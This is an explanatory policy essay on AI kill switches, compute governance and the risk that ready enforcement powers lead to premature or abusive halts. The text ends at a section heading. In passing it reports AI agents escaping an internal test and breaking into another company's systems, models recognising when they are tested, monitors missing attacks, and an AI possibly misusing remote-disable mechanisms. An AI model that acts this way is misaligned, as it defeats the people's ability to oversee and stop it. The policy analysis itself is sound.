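# Does ready enforcement capacity make governments too quick to restrict AI?

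## What ready enforcement capacity is and what it costs to use

Ready enforcement capacity consists of the legal powers, technical controls, information and staff that a government maintains in advance so that it can restrict artificial intelligence (AI) soon after deciding to. A restriction can be partial, such as a limit on who may use a model, or it can be a halt, an order that stops or suspends the training, release or operation of an AI system. Most of the discussion concerns frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time.

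Governments have long kept powers of this kind for other technologies. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, grounded two models of the Boeing 737 by emergency order in March 2019. Governments have built much less for AI. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven contained a binding requirement about stopping.

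Some proposals to build more enforcement capacity come from people who expect to need a halt to AI development. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) call the infrastructure for a halt an "Off Switch". They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favours an eventual worldwide halt. Other proposals come from people who want to avoid regulating too early. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) propose that governments gather information, staff and legal powers now and decide about restrictions later. Ready capacity makes AI easier to restrict, which some people see as its purpose and others see as a danger.

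### Authority, knowledge, means and people

An order to halt an AI system needs a legal basis, or the company can ignore it and a court can set it aside. Article 93(1)(c) of the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission order a provider to limit access to its general-purpose model, take the model off the market or recall it. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. In South Korea, the head of any central government agency can require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The United States, as Perez shows, has no AI-specific law that lets officials halt a running system, though they can invoke older laws.

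The government must also know which companies to address, which models they run and on which machines, and roughly what those models can do. In July 2026 about 1,200 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks largely on their own) broke out of an internal test at OpenAI, and 700 of them compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing its source, and OpenAI took four days to trace it to its own agents. During that time, even an official with full legal authority would not have known which company to call.

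To stop a model running in a known data centre, the operator can block its users, end the running processes or cut the power. However, Axios noted in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* that no single switch can turn off a strong system, because such systems run across many computers. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, judge a shutdown fairly simple while the system stays inside data centres, but they are unsure that anyone could shut it down once it has spread widely over personal computers.

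Finally, people have to read the reports, carry out the order and check that the machines are off. Axios reports that an automated monitor at OpenAI alerts staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous, and they must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. Governments struggle to hire people for comparable work because private pay can exceed government salaries by orders of magnitude. Winter and Bullock suggest a "reserve corps" of outside experts whom the US government could call in during an emergency.

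Stopping an AI system takes both legal authority and technology, and which one is usually missing depends on the kind of system. Perez had two language models sort 1,213 reported incidents of AI harm, and found that nobody had stopped the system in 972 of them. In 340 of those cases, somebody could have used an existing stop but did not. In the other 632, a stop was possible but lacked legal authority in 506 cases and technology in 126. Among systems that act with little supervision, by contrast, technology was lacking in 30 of 35 cases. The large legal share should be read with some caution, because Perez's coding rules treated deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps. The figures for autonomous systems are also weak evidence about frontier models, since 23 of those 30 cases involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents.

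### Why compute is the usual point of control

Most plans for restricting frontier AI act on compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI models. Developers also need data and algorithms, which anyone can copy, but compute comes from physical chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) sets out four properties that make compute easier to govern.

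Compute is detectable because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips in large data centres that use a lot of electricity. It is excludable because a government can keep chips from a particular buyer, as the United States has tried to keep advanced chips from China, though it can hardly take back an algorithm. It is quantifiable because engineers can count the operations that chips perform, so a rule can apply only to training runs above a stated size, such as 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Chip production is also concentrated, with several steps in the supply chain depending on a small number of companies, often just one, according to Heim, Anderljung and colleagues in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of the longer paper.

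*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes how governments could turn these properties into control. They would track new chips from the factories that make them, require owners to move every large cluster into a monitored data centre, and limit the compute that anyone may spend on a single training run. Monitors would then check for runs above the limit, and an official who wanted to stop one would know where it was and who operated it. Governments would start from a favourable position because most of the world's AI chips, weighted by performance, are already in relatively few large data centres.

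This control is much stronger over training than over use. According to Barnett, a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk. Once outsiders have a copy, a government can no longer end the model's use by controlling the large data centres.

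Better algorithms also weaken the control by reducing the compute needed for a given level of ability. Estimates of this reduction range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. If a training run needs 100,000 chips today, a run of the same length on the same chips would need about 11,000 after two years at the low rate and fewer than 30 at the high rate. The control could therefore remain workable or become useless, depending on the rate. Some specialised models already fall below compute limits. Heim and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold 2, which predicts how proteins fold and took about a hundredth of the compute used to train models like GPT-4. A limit low enough to cover a dangerous model of that size would also cover many harmless ones.

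### The five parts of the activation cost

The activation cost is the time, money, legal work and political support a decision-maker needs to put a restriction into effect. It consists of building the machinery, obtaining legal authority, gathering evidence, justifying the decision and bearing the economic loss. Preparation can put the machinery and authority in place in advance and shorten the search for evidence, but most of the work of justification and most of the economic loss remain.

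A government that starts from nothing has to find the chips, appoint inspectors and work out with operators how to cut a system off. In 2025, Barnett and colleagues saw no technical hurdle to tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres or installing controls there, including kill switches for chips. They gave location tracking and usage limits built into the chips their lowest grade, which is for tools without a working prototype. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank that has proposed chips that run only with a valid licence, is more hopeful. According to Axios, it thinks versions of the technology exist and need hardening against evasion. Preparing in advance moves the expense earlier without eliminating it, and the public pays for the inspectors even if no halt ever comes.

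Legal authority can take years to obtain if a government doesn't already have it. Winter and Bullock show how hard it is to legislate in the United States by noting that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. Where a suitable power already exists, a letter may be enough to impose a restriction. The US Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models by letter in June 2026. It most likely used export-control rules that, as Rozenshtein explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), let it impose a licence requirement at once without public consultation. Even with a power in place, the government still risks a lawsuit over whether that power covers the case at hand, and the risk is larger when officials stretch an old law to a new technology.

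Preparation helps mainly with gathering background evidence, such as which models exist, what they can do and how their developers guard them. The Biden administration proposed a rule that would have required developers of the most advanced systems to report this information to the Commerce Department. Winter and Bullock put the burden at roughly one email every few months from each of about five companies. The government dropped the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. A halt also requires evidence about a particular system at a particular moment, which nobody can collect in advance and even the developer can find hard to get. Anthropic tested its automated monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials. According to Axios, the monitoring missed the same half of the attacks in every trial and caught only eight every time.

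The justification burden is the part of the activation cost that comes from having to give reasons, win consent and face review. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that has not become law, would require the Secretary of Homeland Security to determine that a serious incident had occurred before ordering a shutdown, and then to report to Congress and answer any challenge in court. Officials can rehearse these steps but cannot complete them beforehand, because the reasons concern a case that has not yet arisen. The size of the burden depends on how legislators write the power, so two governments with the same inspectors and kill switches can face very different activation costs.

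The economic loss begins when the order takes effect. Developers lose revenue, users lose a service they may have built their work around, and the decision-maker is held responsible for both losses. In the most severe case Barnett considers, states that do not trust each other's monitoring shut down their AI chips and give up even the benefits of existing models. Preparation can reduce this loss where it allows a narrower order. The June 2026 directive covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality and withdrew the models from everyone. A company able to identify which users were foreign nationals could have kept serving the others.

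### Thresholds, premature halts and false alarms

The activation threshold is the lowest probability of real danger at which the decision-maker will order a halt. A minister who would act on a one-in-five chance that a model is dangerous, but on nothing less, has a threshold of 20 percent. The threshold depends partly on how much harm the minister fears and partly on the activation cost. Other things being equal, someone who needs a new statute has reason to wait for stronger signs of danger than someone who needs only to sign a letter. Whether officials behave this way is an empirical question. Even advocates of a halt have not settled where the threshold should be. Barnett and Scher list the right balance between false alarms and missed dangers among the open questions about their Off Switch.

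A halt is premature if the evidence at the time is too weak to justify the losses it would cause. It is a false alarm if the danger turns out not to have been real, even if ordering the halt was reasonable. Suppose a company's logs show a model copying itself to an outside server, two independent laboratories confirm the logs, and a regulator halts the model. A week later, investigators discover that an employee forged the logs. The halt was a false alarm, but it was not premature. If the regulator had acted on a single anonymous message, the halt would have been premature even if the model had later proved dangerous. Showing that a government acted too quickly therefore requires evidence of what officials knew at the time, which a list of halts that turned out to be unnecessary doesn't provide.

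A power can also change what developers do when the government never issues an order, and then nobody bears the burden of activating it. A threat effect is a change in behaviour caused by a power that the government has not used against the party concerned. For example, one developer might run extra tests because the European Commission could recall its model, while another might hurry its release for the same reason.

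## The case for making a halt cheap and quick

The main argument for building enforcement capacity in advance concerns time. Its supporters think that governments could learn of a serious danger from AI very late, and that a government starting from nothing would need years to respond. In steps, the argument is:

1. Clear evidence that an AI system is dangerous may appear only shortly before it is too late to stop it.
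2. Governments need years to set up chip tracking, legal authority and ways of checking that others comply.
3. A government that starts preparing after the warning will therefore not be ready in time.
4. A government without prepared tools will improvise, and its improvised tools will be worse.

Supporters conclude that governments should now start building the tools for a halt. People who doubt the danger can agree, since a government with these tools can still decide not to use them.

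Refineries and chemical plants already have emergency systems that halt a process under hazardous conditions, as *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) points out. AI is a harder case because no single owner controls all the machines it runs on, and there is no agreement on which conditions are hazardous.

### Late warnings and long preparation

MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a digest of Barnett and Scher's paper, warns that a small disaster may not come before a large one. Tests may not reveal the danger either. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, told Canadian parliamentarians in November 2025 that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, which makes safety tests less reliable (House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics, *Evidence*, 2025). Even good evidence may not settle the matter quickly, because, as Barnett and Scher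 observe, evidence that convinces some people often leaves others unmoved.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 partly tests these claims. It warned governments while people could still stop the systems involved, which counts against the expectation that warnings will come too late, although the next one may not be so mild. Within the month, members of Congress responded with the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require the leading AI companies to build a shutdown switch (Stan, *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*, 2026). Its sponsor, Ted Lieu, considers it necessary to prevent "catastrophic harm" (Roll Call, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). The bill has still not become law, which supports the view that governments prepare slowly.

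The time needed to build the infrastructure for a halt is less certain than the argument suggests. MIRI writes that it "could take years". In the original paper, Barnett and Scher estimate that it would take "months or more" if world leaders and AI companies decided tomorrow to build it. They leave open which parts need long preparation and which could follow at short notice. A government may need very little to restrict one cooperative domestic company, since the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models by letter. A worldwide halt could more plausibly take years to prepare, because rival states would have to check on each other and may need new kinds of chips to do so.

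Delay could also make the work harder. MIRI expects chip tracking to become much less promising if the supply chain expands first.

Barnett and Scher describe two ways governments might improvise a halt. One country might gain a decisive lead in AI and force the others to stop, which would give it unilateral power over them. Or countries might sabotage each other's AI projects, at the risk of war. They think an early agreement with the same rules for every member would be safer than either. This part of the argument assumes that governments would act even without good tools. If they would otherwise do nothing, preparation would add new halts rather than replace bad ones with better ones.

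### What the proposals would build

The Off Switch is the most ambitious of the proposals. It would allow a legitimate authority to stop all dangerous AI development and use worldwide, for decades if necessary. Barnett and Scher name the US government, the United Nations Security Council and a coalition of states as possible authorities. The authority would need ways to find and shut down unsafe projects and to confirm that nobody was continuing elsewhere. It could choose among several levels of halt, differing in length and in the activities covered.

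Barnett and Scher expect a full halt to happen in three stages. Governments would first deal with any emergency, such as an AI that had escaped its developers. They would then pause dangerous development for months or years while they set up a moratorium that could last much longer. The United States might pause alone at first, while negotiating with other countries, if its companies were far enough ahead. If their lead were small, China would have to pause at the same time.

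Bourgon told the Canadian committee that the political will for this does not exist today, but that he wants governments to have the capability in case that will appears. He said "branding is hard" because an off switch sounds like a way to end all AI. He would keep self-driving cars, today's chatbots and AI tools for drug discovery, and stop only the race towards systems that exceed humans in every way.

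Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, describes a narrower plan in *d/acc* (2025). He would start with liability rules that let people sue those responsible for harm from AI. If he became convinced that something stronger was needed, he would want the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 percent for one to two years. He thinks a year of work in "wartime mode" could achieve as much as a century of complacent work.

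Under Buterin's scheme, manufacturers would put a small security chip into industrial AI hardware, but not into consumer devices. The hardware would keep running only if it received three digital signatures every week, one from each of three major international bodies, at least one of which would have no military ties. The signatures would be the same for every machine, so the signatories could not keep one running without keeping them all running. Buterin prefers this to shutdown by legal order because governments tend to exempt their own militaries from laws.

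This design makes a halt very easy to start. The machines stop automatically if a signature doesn't arrive, so nobody has to issue an order, and any one of the three bodies can withhold its signature. A deadlock or a technical fault could also stop them. The design has to be in place early, because it works only on hardware that contains the security chip.

Better algorithms would gradually undo the cut. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, developers with a tenth of their former compute would regain their former capabilities in a little over two years, and developers with a hundredth in about four and a half. Buterin's pause would fit within either period. At sixtyfold improvement a year, the highest estimate of algorithmic progress,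 the same recoveries would take about seven months and just over a year. Progress would probably slow during a pause, because researchers also need compute for their experiments. Buterin calls the scheme a stopgap and expects laptops to match today's supercomputers in about five years.

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a "Compute Pause Button" that would prevent training runs above a set size. It would combine limits built into the hardware, a worldwide register of chips and their buyers, and legal controls on making and exporting chips. They think the system would be liable to collapse if any of these were missing. They acknowledge that some of the mechanisms, particularly those that require hardware changes, are not ready.

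In a 2026 essay on restraining AI development, Carlsmith uses "building the brakes" to mean giving humanity the option to slow down if stronger evidence shows that safety requires it. Within a country, he would require developers to get a neutral body's approval of a detailed safety case before each dangerous step. Between countries, he thinks controls on compute could prevent the most dangerous systems for at least a few years, which he considers the most valuable years for safety research.

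He also thinks an international halt could be difficult to end. Before a developer could resume, inspectors, some of whom might work for a rival state, would have to examine its methods. The leading country might then have to choose between revealing its secrets and staying stopped. An international halt could therefore take a long time to end even if it started quickly, which adds to its drawbacks.

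### What would set off a halt

Barnett and Scher expect that a warning shot could trigger the emergency stage. Their examples include a small disaster, an autonomous AI that slowly gathers resources, and an AI that attempts something against its developers' wishes and fails. MIRI adds that governments might decide not to wait for such an event. Buterin has a narrower condition and would pause when a system close to superintelligence started to do things that risked catastrophic damage. Carlsmith would reassess the evidence at each new level of capability and let development continue when the evidence met the standard.

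All of these triggers depend on someone's judgement about danger. At the Canadian hearing, the lawyer Antoine Guilmain questioned whether a legislature should put a moratorium on a technology that nobody can define. Al Ramiah and colleagues avoid much of this problem by using compute as the trigger. They argue that tests for dangerous abilities can miss dangers nobody has thought of, whereas regulators can count computing operations before a model exists.

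The limit would have to fall as algorithms improved, so they want regulators to be able to lower it quickly. They point to the European Commission, which can update the thresholds in the AI Act without full approval from the European Parliament. Such a power makes restrictions even easier to impose, because officials could extend them to smaller models without a new law.

### Why supporters want some additional halts

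Critics object that having enforcement tools ready would make halts more likely. MIRI has no reason to deny this, because it regards an eventual halt as the best way to avoid human extinction. Buterin and Carlsmith want the option of a halt, but would use it only if the evidence called for it. Carlsmith thinks never building superintelligence would be a serious mistake.

People who want governments only to have the option of a halt can still answer the objection. Suppose officials believe a new model has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and think that risk justifies the economic loss of stopping it. If they first need a new law and a staff of inspectors, they may let the model run anyway. With the tools ready, they would stop it. Having them ready is meant to lead to more halts, because some that should happen are now too difficult to order. The power to order a halt might also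 make developers more careful, even if no government used it.

Carlsmith argues that if there are realistic cases in which humanity survives only by restraining AI, people who oppose all restraint are planning to die in those cases. But he also considers the harm of waiting. About 0.75 percent of the world's population dies each year, and he puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from other causes at 0.1 percent. Even if safe superintelligence would remove both risks, he calculates, another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks safety research could easily achieve this for several years, though perhaps not for decades.

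The calculation supports a temporary halt better than an indefinite one. It also leaves out the harm from false alarms. Whether a lower threshold is better overall depends on how often officials would stop harmless systems and how much damage each kind of mistake would do.

The defence of additional halts also assumes that the people in charge would use the power mainly for halts that should happen. Making halts easier to start would help them just as much if they wanted to punish a political opponent or protect a favoured company. Carlsmith states this assumption when he describes an ideal world, in which governments start and stop restraint rationally and without serious side effects. He does not think the real world is like that, and his greatest worry about restraint is that it could concentrate power. This worry applies less to a domestic regulator, which can stop a company's AI without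 controlling any AI itself.

Barnett and Scher accept that someone could abuse an Off Switch for authoritarian ends. They rate the risk of a lasting bad regime as medium under their plan, the same as under today's light regulation. They hope to contain it through careful design and joint enforcement by many countries, which would take the decision away from any single government. Buterin would do the same with the all-or-nothing signatures, which would prevent a government from stopping a rival's machines while its own kept running.

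Legislatures and governments are now discussing national powers. Chen (2026), in *California governor wants to implement a kill switch for frontier AI models*, reported that California's governor called in September 2026 for an expert panel to develop new safety measures, including a kill switch. The British government rejected calls for a switch the same month. Hale (2026), in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, reported the objection that American superintelligences would overwhelm Britain anyway. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warns that it is still unclear who would use such switches, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order one company to shut down its model while its competitors continued.

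## The case that a ready power will be misused

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a reason to build powers of control in advance and also describes how they could go wrong. He suggests that a future technology could let one person or a small group cause mass destruction. He argues that civilisation would then be very unlikely to escape devastation unless states could watch people closely enough to intercept anyone preparing an attack. As an illustration of what this might require, he imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, with software monitoring the feeds for suspicious activity. If the price fell to about $140 per person a year, the system would cost less than 1 percent of world output.

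### Turnkey totalitarianism

Such a system would take many years to build, but the warning might come only hours or days ahead. Bostrom therefore considers building it early and leaving it mostly unused, in what he calls "standby mode". He concedes that this would bring some of the harms of actual social control, and in particular "may make oppressive outcomes more likely". He quotes Julian Sanchez, a privacy policy analyst, who imagined compulsory cameras in homes that officials could switch on only with a warrant. Even if officials respected the law for many years, Sanchez wrote, the cameras would be hard to dismantle, and too powerful in the hands of people acting from panic, malice or misplaced confidence. Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that building such a system creates a risk even if nobody intends to use it that way.

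Bostrom doesn't conclude that governments should refrain. Safeguards might reduce the risk, such as a rule that several independent parties must consent before the system operates, though he leaves open how likely this is to work. Building the system carefully in calm times might also prevent a more dangerous project in a crisis, and so make totalitarianism less likely. Even if it made totalitarianism more likely, the protection might be worth the risk. Bostrom doesn't judge whether the benefits outweigh the dangers. He claims only that the possibility of such technologies is one reason to strengthen preventive policing and global governance.

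Two replies to Bostrom are less optimistic. In *The Paradox of Turnkey Totalitarianism*, Max Borders objects that nobody regulates the regulators, and that even a wise leader eventually hands the power to someone worse. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Milan Ćirković suggests that expanded surveillance, even if well meant, could radicalise people and so create more of the attackers it is meant to catch. This is a hypothesis, since his main illustration comes from a novel.

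Enforcement capacity for AI would be much narrower than the system Bostrom imagined, because inspectors would watch data centres rather than homes. Sastry and colleagues estimate that AI chips for data centres were about one in 400,000 of the chips produced in 2022. The worry about successors still applies, since the inspectors and switches would remain when other people took office.

### The argument in five premises

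Critics of ready enforcement capacity can build a fuller argument from this concern:

1. Governments use a power more often when it is cheaper to use.
2. The additional uses rest on weaker evidence.
3. The people who decide have aims besides safety.
4. Restrictions outlast the reasons for them.
5. Officials can turn a power built for one purpose to another, and outsiders can seize it.

People who make this case conclude that ready capacity will lead to many harmful restrictions. Their argument doesn't require dishonest officials, because frequent halts on weak evidence would do damage even if everyone involved cared only about safety. It also doesn't need every premise to be true, since restrictions could fall on the wrong companies even if they always ended on time.

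### Cheaper use and weaker evidence

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should treat AI like earlier general-purpose technologies. They want governments to invest in resilience, society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm. They oppose most nonproliferation policies, which limit who can obtain powerful AI, for example by licensing developers or banning the release of model weights.

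Their follow-up essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), explains why governments may choose restriction anyway. Resilience requires legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, which the US government manages badly. Restricting AI companies requires only a decision by the executive branch, for instance under the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry. Ready enforcement capacity would make this choice even easier.

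Supporters of preparation can reply that the remaining obstacles to using a power, mainly having to justify it and the economic loss it would cause, might deter officials enough. Researchers could test this by comparing how often a government invoked the same power before and after the procedure for invoking it changed. Comparing how often easy-to-invoke and difficult powers are used would be misleading, because legislatures tend to create easy powers where they expect emergencies.

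If making halts easier does lower the threshold for ordering them, the additional halts must rest on weaker evidence. If a minister's threshold fell from 20 to 10 percent, for example, the additional halts would apply to models that seemed to have a 10 to 20 percent chance of being dangerous. Such evidence may still be strong enough if the possible harm is very large. Fear can push the threshold lower still. Bostrom expects that if attackers had destroyed a few great cities, the public would support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

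Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can set such a threshold sensibly. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and poker players can calculate their odds from the rules of the game. Nobody has a comparable record or model for catastrophic AI risk, and forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude, so an official who wanted a halt could find an estimate to support it. Narayanan and Kapoor also hold that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

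Governments still have to judge the danger despite Narayanan and Kapoor's scepticism, since letting a model run also relies on some view of it. Preparation could also improve the evidence. Inspectors and reporting rules might reveal dangers that officials would otherwise have known nothing about, so some additional halts could rest on stronger evidence than before. Narayanan and Kapoor favour transparency requirements, early-warning systems and more technical expertise in government, and they advise policymakers to be more willing to change course. They accept much of the information-gathering involved in enforcement capacity but oppose most of the restrictions it could support.

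Speed can also make a restriction worse by leaving no time to narrow it. Kapoor and Narayanan recount that after the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. An official who orders a shutdown within hours has no time for that kind of revision.

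Outside experts could test whether officials act on weaker evidence when a power is easy to use. They would rate the evidence in the files officials had when they ordered each halt, without knowing what happened afterwards. If the evidence was rated about as strong for halts under easily used powers as for halts under powers that are harder to use, that would count against the premise.

### Aims besides safety

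In *The Economic Role of Political Institutions* (1995), the political scientist Barry Weingast describes how markets need a state strong enough to protect property and enforce contracts, but a state that strong can also take its citizens' wealth. In an essay for the Hoover Institution, Stephen Haber, Douglass North and Weingast explain that governments have powerful incentives to take that wealth, because they need revenue to survive and important supporters demand benefits that often come at someone else's expense.

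The dilemma also applies to a state that can halt a dangerous AI model. Suppose one company's model has started breaking into other companies' computers, while the head of a second company has criticised the president. The government knows where both models run, and the same kind of order could shut down either. If the government first had to pass a law and hire inspectors, the critic's company would probably be safe, because few politicians would spend years on a grudge. With the law and inspectors already in place, acting on the grudge may require only a signed order.

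Requiring officials to justify a restriction in court can still separate real dangers from grudges. Officials with logs of the break-ins can satisfy a court fairly easily, while officials acting on a grudge have to invent a danger or exaggerate a small one. This protection fails if the law lets officials keep the evidence secret or if judges accept any mention of national security as sufficient.

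Weingast looked to limited government, meaning institutions that credibly commit the state to respecting rights, as a safeguard against the misuse of power. He examined how federalism helped to provide such limits in England and the United States. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast, 1997) argues that limits on government last only if officials find it in their own interest to respect them. This requires citizens to coordinate to defend one another's rights, which is difficult when a violation affects them unequally. If the government halted a critic's AI model, rival developers would need to object even though they stood to gain the critic's customers. They might do so if they feared that their own models could be halted next.

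Companies may also want governments to use this power. Sastry and colleagues warn that greater government control over compute would give powerful actors, including corporations, more reason to try to capture the regulator. Even restrictions with a real safety purpose can favour a few firms. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) criticises limits on access to Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, for concentrating control over AI in a few companies.

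The US government has already used a security power against an AI company, designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Kapoor and Narayanan cite the designation as a worrying example of state control.

The designation alone doesn't show what officials were aiming at, and it suggests a reply to the critics. The government acted against Anthropic without a purpose-built system for halting AI, so refusing to build one would leave companies exposed to older and vaguer powers. A new power with clear conditions might protect them better if it replaced the old ones, but a legislature could easily add it and keep the old ones.

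Comparing the models that governments restrict with similar models they leave alone would provide better evidence. The premise would gain support if models from political critics or foreign competitors faced more restrictions than equally dangerous models from other developers, and would lose support if danger alone explained which models were restricted.

### Restrictions that outlast their reasons

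Narayanan and Kapoor expect nonproliferation to need ever stricter enforcement because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and training costs keep falling. A government that begins by licensing a few developers may later have to restrict open-weight models to achieve the same effect. In their later essay, they ask whether supporters would go on to require approval for every new model or limit the movement of researchers between countries. They also point out that other powerful digital technologies will follow AI. If each brings similar controls, governments could permanently gain power over what people may build and publish.

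They think the controls would do harm even while working. If many products relied on the same few models, a flaw in one model would affect all the products built on it, much as worms once spread through computers running Microsoft Windows. Fewer researchers would have the access they need for safety work. Society might also neglect its other defences and be badly exposed once someone leaked a model's weights.

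This objection is much stronger against a years-long halt than a brief one. A regulator who orders one company to switch off malfunctioning agents for a week doesn't have to stop the rest of the world from gaining similar abilities. Restrictions can also start small, and Kapoor and Narayanan themselves call chip export controls a modest intervention. The slippery slope they describe occurs only if governments refuse to give up when the first restrictions stop working.

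A restriction can also come to cover more companies without any new decision. Sastry and colleagues estimated in 2024 that renting enough compute for a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would cost at least $100 million, so a rule set at that level would affect only large companies. As developers use more compute, the same rule may cover a sizeable part of the industry. Sastry and colleagues recommend that regulators review their thresholds at least once a year and check whether the controls still achieve their purpose.

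Governments sometimes abandon controls on technology. In the 1990s, the US government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, court rulings and executive decisions eventually rolled back the restrictions, and encryption then became the basis of online banking and commerce. They also note that terrorism following the invention of dynamite helped expand FBI surveillance. We cannot infer from either case how often restrictions persist.

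Legislators could make every halt expire unless officials renewed it with fresh evidence. Each order would have to state its reason and the conditions for lifting it, so that researchers could judge whether the rule worked by measuring how long restrictions continued after those conditions were met. Even if every restriction ended as soon as its conditions were met, Sanchez's worry about the enforcement machinery itself would remain, because the machinery would still be in place after the orders ended.

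### New purposes and new hands

Sastry and colleagues argue for governing compute but call it a "double-edged sword" that could infringe civil liberties and entrench authoritarian regimes. Records of who uses large amounts of compute could expose private activity or trade secrets, and a central store of them would attract spies. Record keepers might also use them for purposes unrelated to dangerous models. To limit these risks, Sastry and colleagues suggest technology that would show a regulator only whether a computation complied with the rules.

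Sastry and colleagues also see a danger in chips that regulators can disable remotely, for instance by not renewing a digital licence, because an attacker, or an AI system acting against its developers' wishes, might use the same mechanism to disable computers that people depend on. They think such controls may be justified only if the expected harm from AI is extremely high.

The chipmaker Nvidia rejects these controls altogether in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (2025), arguing that a hardware kill switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It compares such a switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. Secure systems use several layers of protection so that one flaw cannot bring down the whole system, whereas a kill switch creates a single point of failure. Nvidia's processors run in medical scanners and air-traffic radar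 systems as well as in AI data centres.

The main precedent for this argument is the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted communications but gave the government a way to read them. Security researchers found flaws that could let others tamper with the system, and the government's access weakened users' trust.

Nvidia sells these chips and has a commercial interest in keeping them free of such controls. Its security argument still has force, particularly against a secret switch built into every processor. It has less force against a switch that the owner knows about and that exists only in data-centre AI chips, since that switch would not affect scanners or radar. It doesn't apply to an order telling a data-centre operator to cut the power. Independent security teams could test whether a switch is secure by attacking prototype chips. A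 successful attack would support Nvidia's argument, while repeated failures by skilled attackers would weaken it without proving that the switch was safe.

Dividing control among several parties could make seizure harder. Sastry and colleagues compare this to the locks on nuclear weapons that require more than one authorised person to open them. An attacker who captures one party cannot stop anything if a halt requires everyone's consent. But under Buterin's weekly signature scheme, all the parties must consent before the machines can run, so capturing one is enough to stop everything.

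Dividing control also doesn't help if the same group captures every holder. Bostrom notes that during the August 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev, its leaders at one point held all three of the Soviet Union's nuclear briefcases. People who seized the power to halt AI would gain less than the coup leaders did, since they could switch models off but not use them as weapons. They could still gain a large advantage by stopping their opponents' systems and leaving their own running.

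## When a lower threshold improves decisions: a worked example

Supporters and critics of ready enforcement capacity can agree that governments would order more halts if halts were easier to carry out, and that the extra halts would rest on weaker evidence. They disagree about whether the extra halts would do more good than harm. A small calculation can show what the answer depends on. Its numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured the real ones.

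### The rule for halting

Suppose an official receives a warning that an AI system is dangerous. The decision depends on four quantities:

- *p* is the probability that the danger is real.
- *H* is the harm that a halt would avert if the danger is real.
- *A* is the activation cost.
- *C* is the cost of the halt to society, such as lost revenue and lost services.

The activation cost normally includes this economic loss, but the example counts it separately, in *C*.

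A halt has an expected benefit of *pH* and costs *A* + *C*. An official who weighs all the costs therefore halts when *pH* is greater than *A* + *C*, that is, when *p* is greater than the activation threshold, (*A* + *C*)/*H*.

Weather forecasters have long used a similar rule, the cost-loss model, which *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) credits to Murphy in 1977 and later to Richardson and Wilks. Under this rule, people should protect themselves when the probability of bad weather exceeds the cost of protection divided by the loss it would prevent. If the forecast gives a 10 percent chance of rain, as in an example from *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015), people should act if protection costs less than 10 percent of the loss it would prevent.

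The rule works only if the probabilities are sound. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) states the rule for perfectly calibrated forecasts, meaning that ice forms on 20 percent of the nights when the forecast gives a 20 percent chance. Forecasters can check their calibration against thousands of past nights. Officials have no such record for catastrophic AI risk, so the example assumes their probabilities are also perfectly calibrated.

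### An official who weighs every cost

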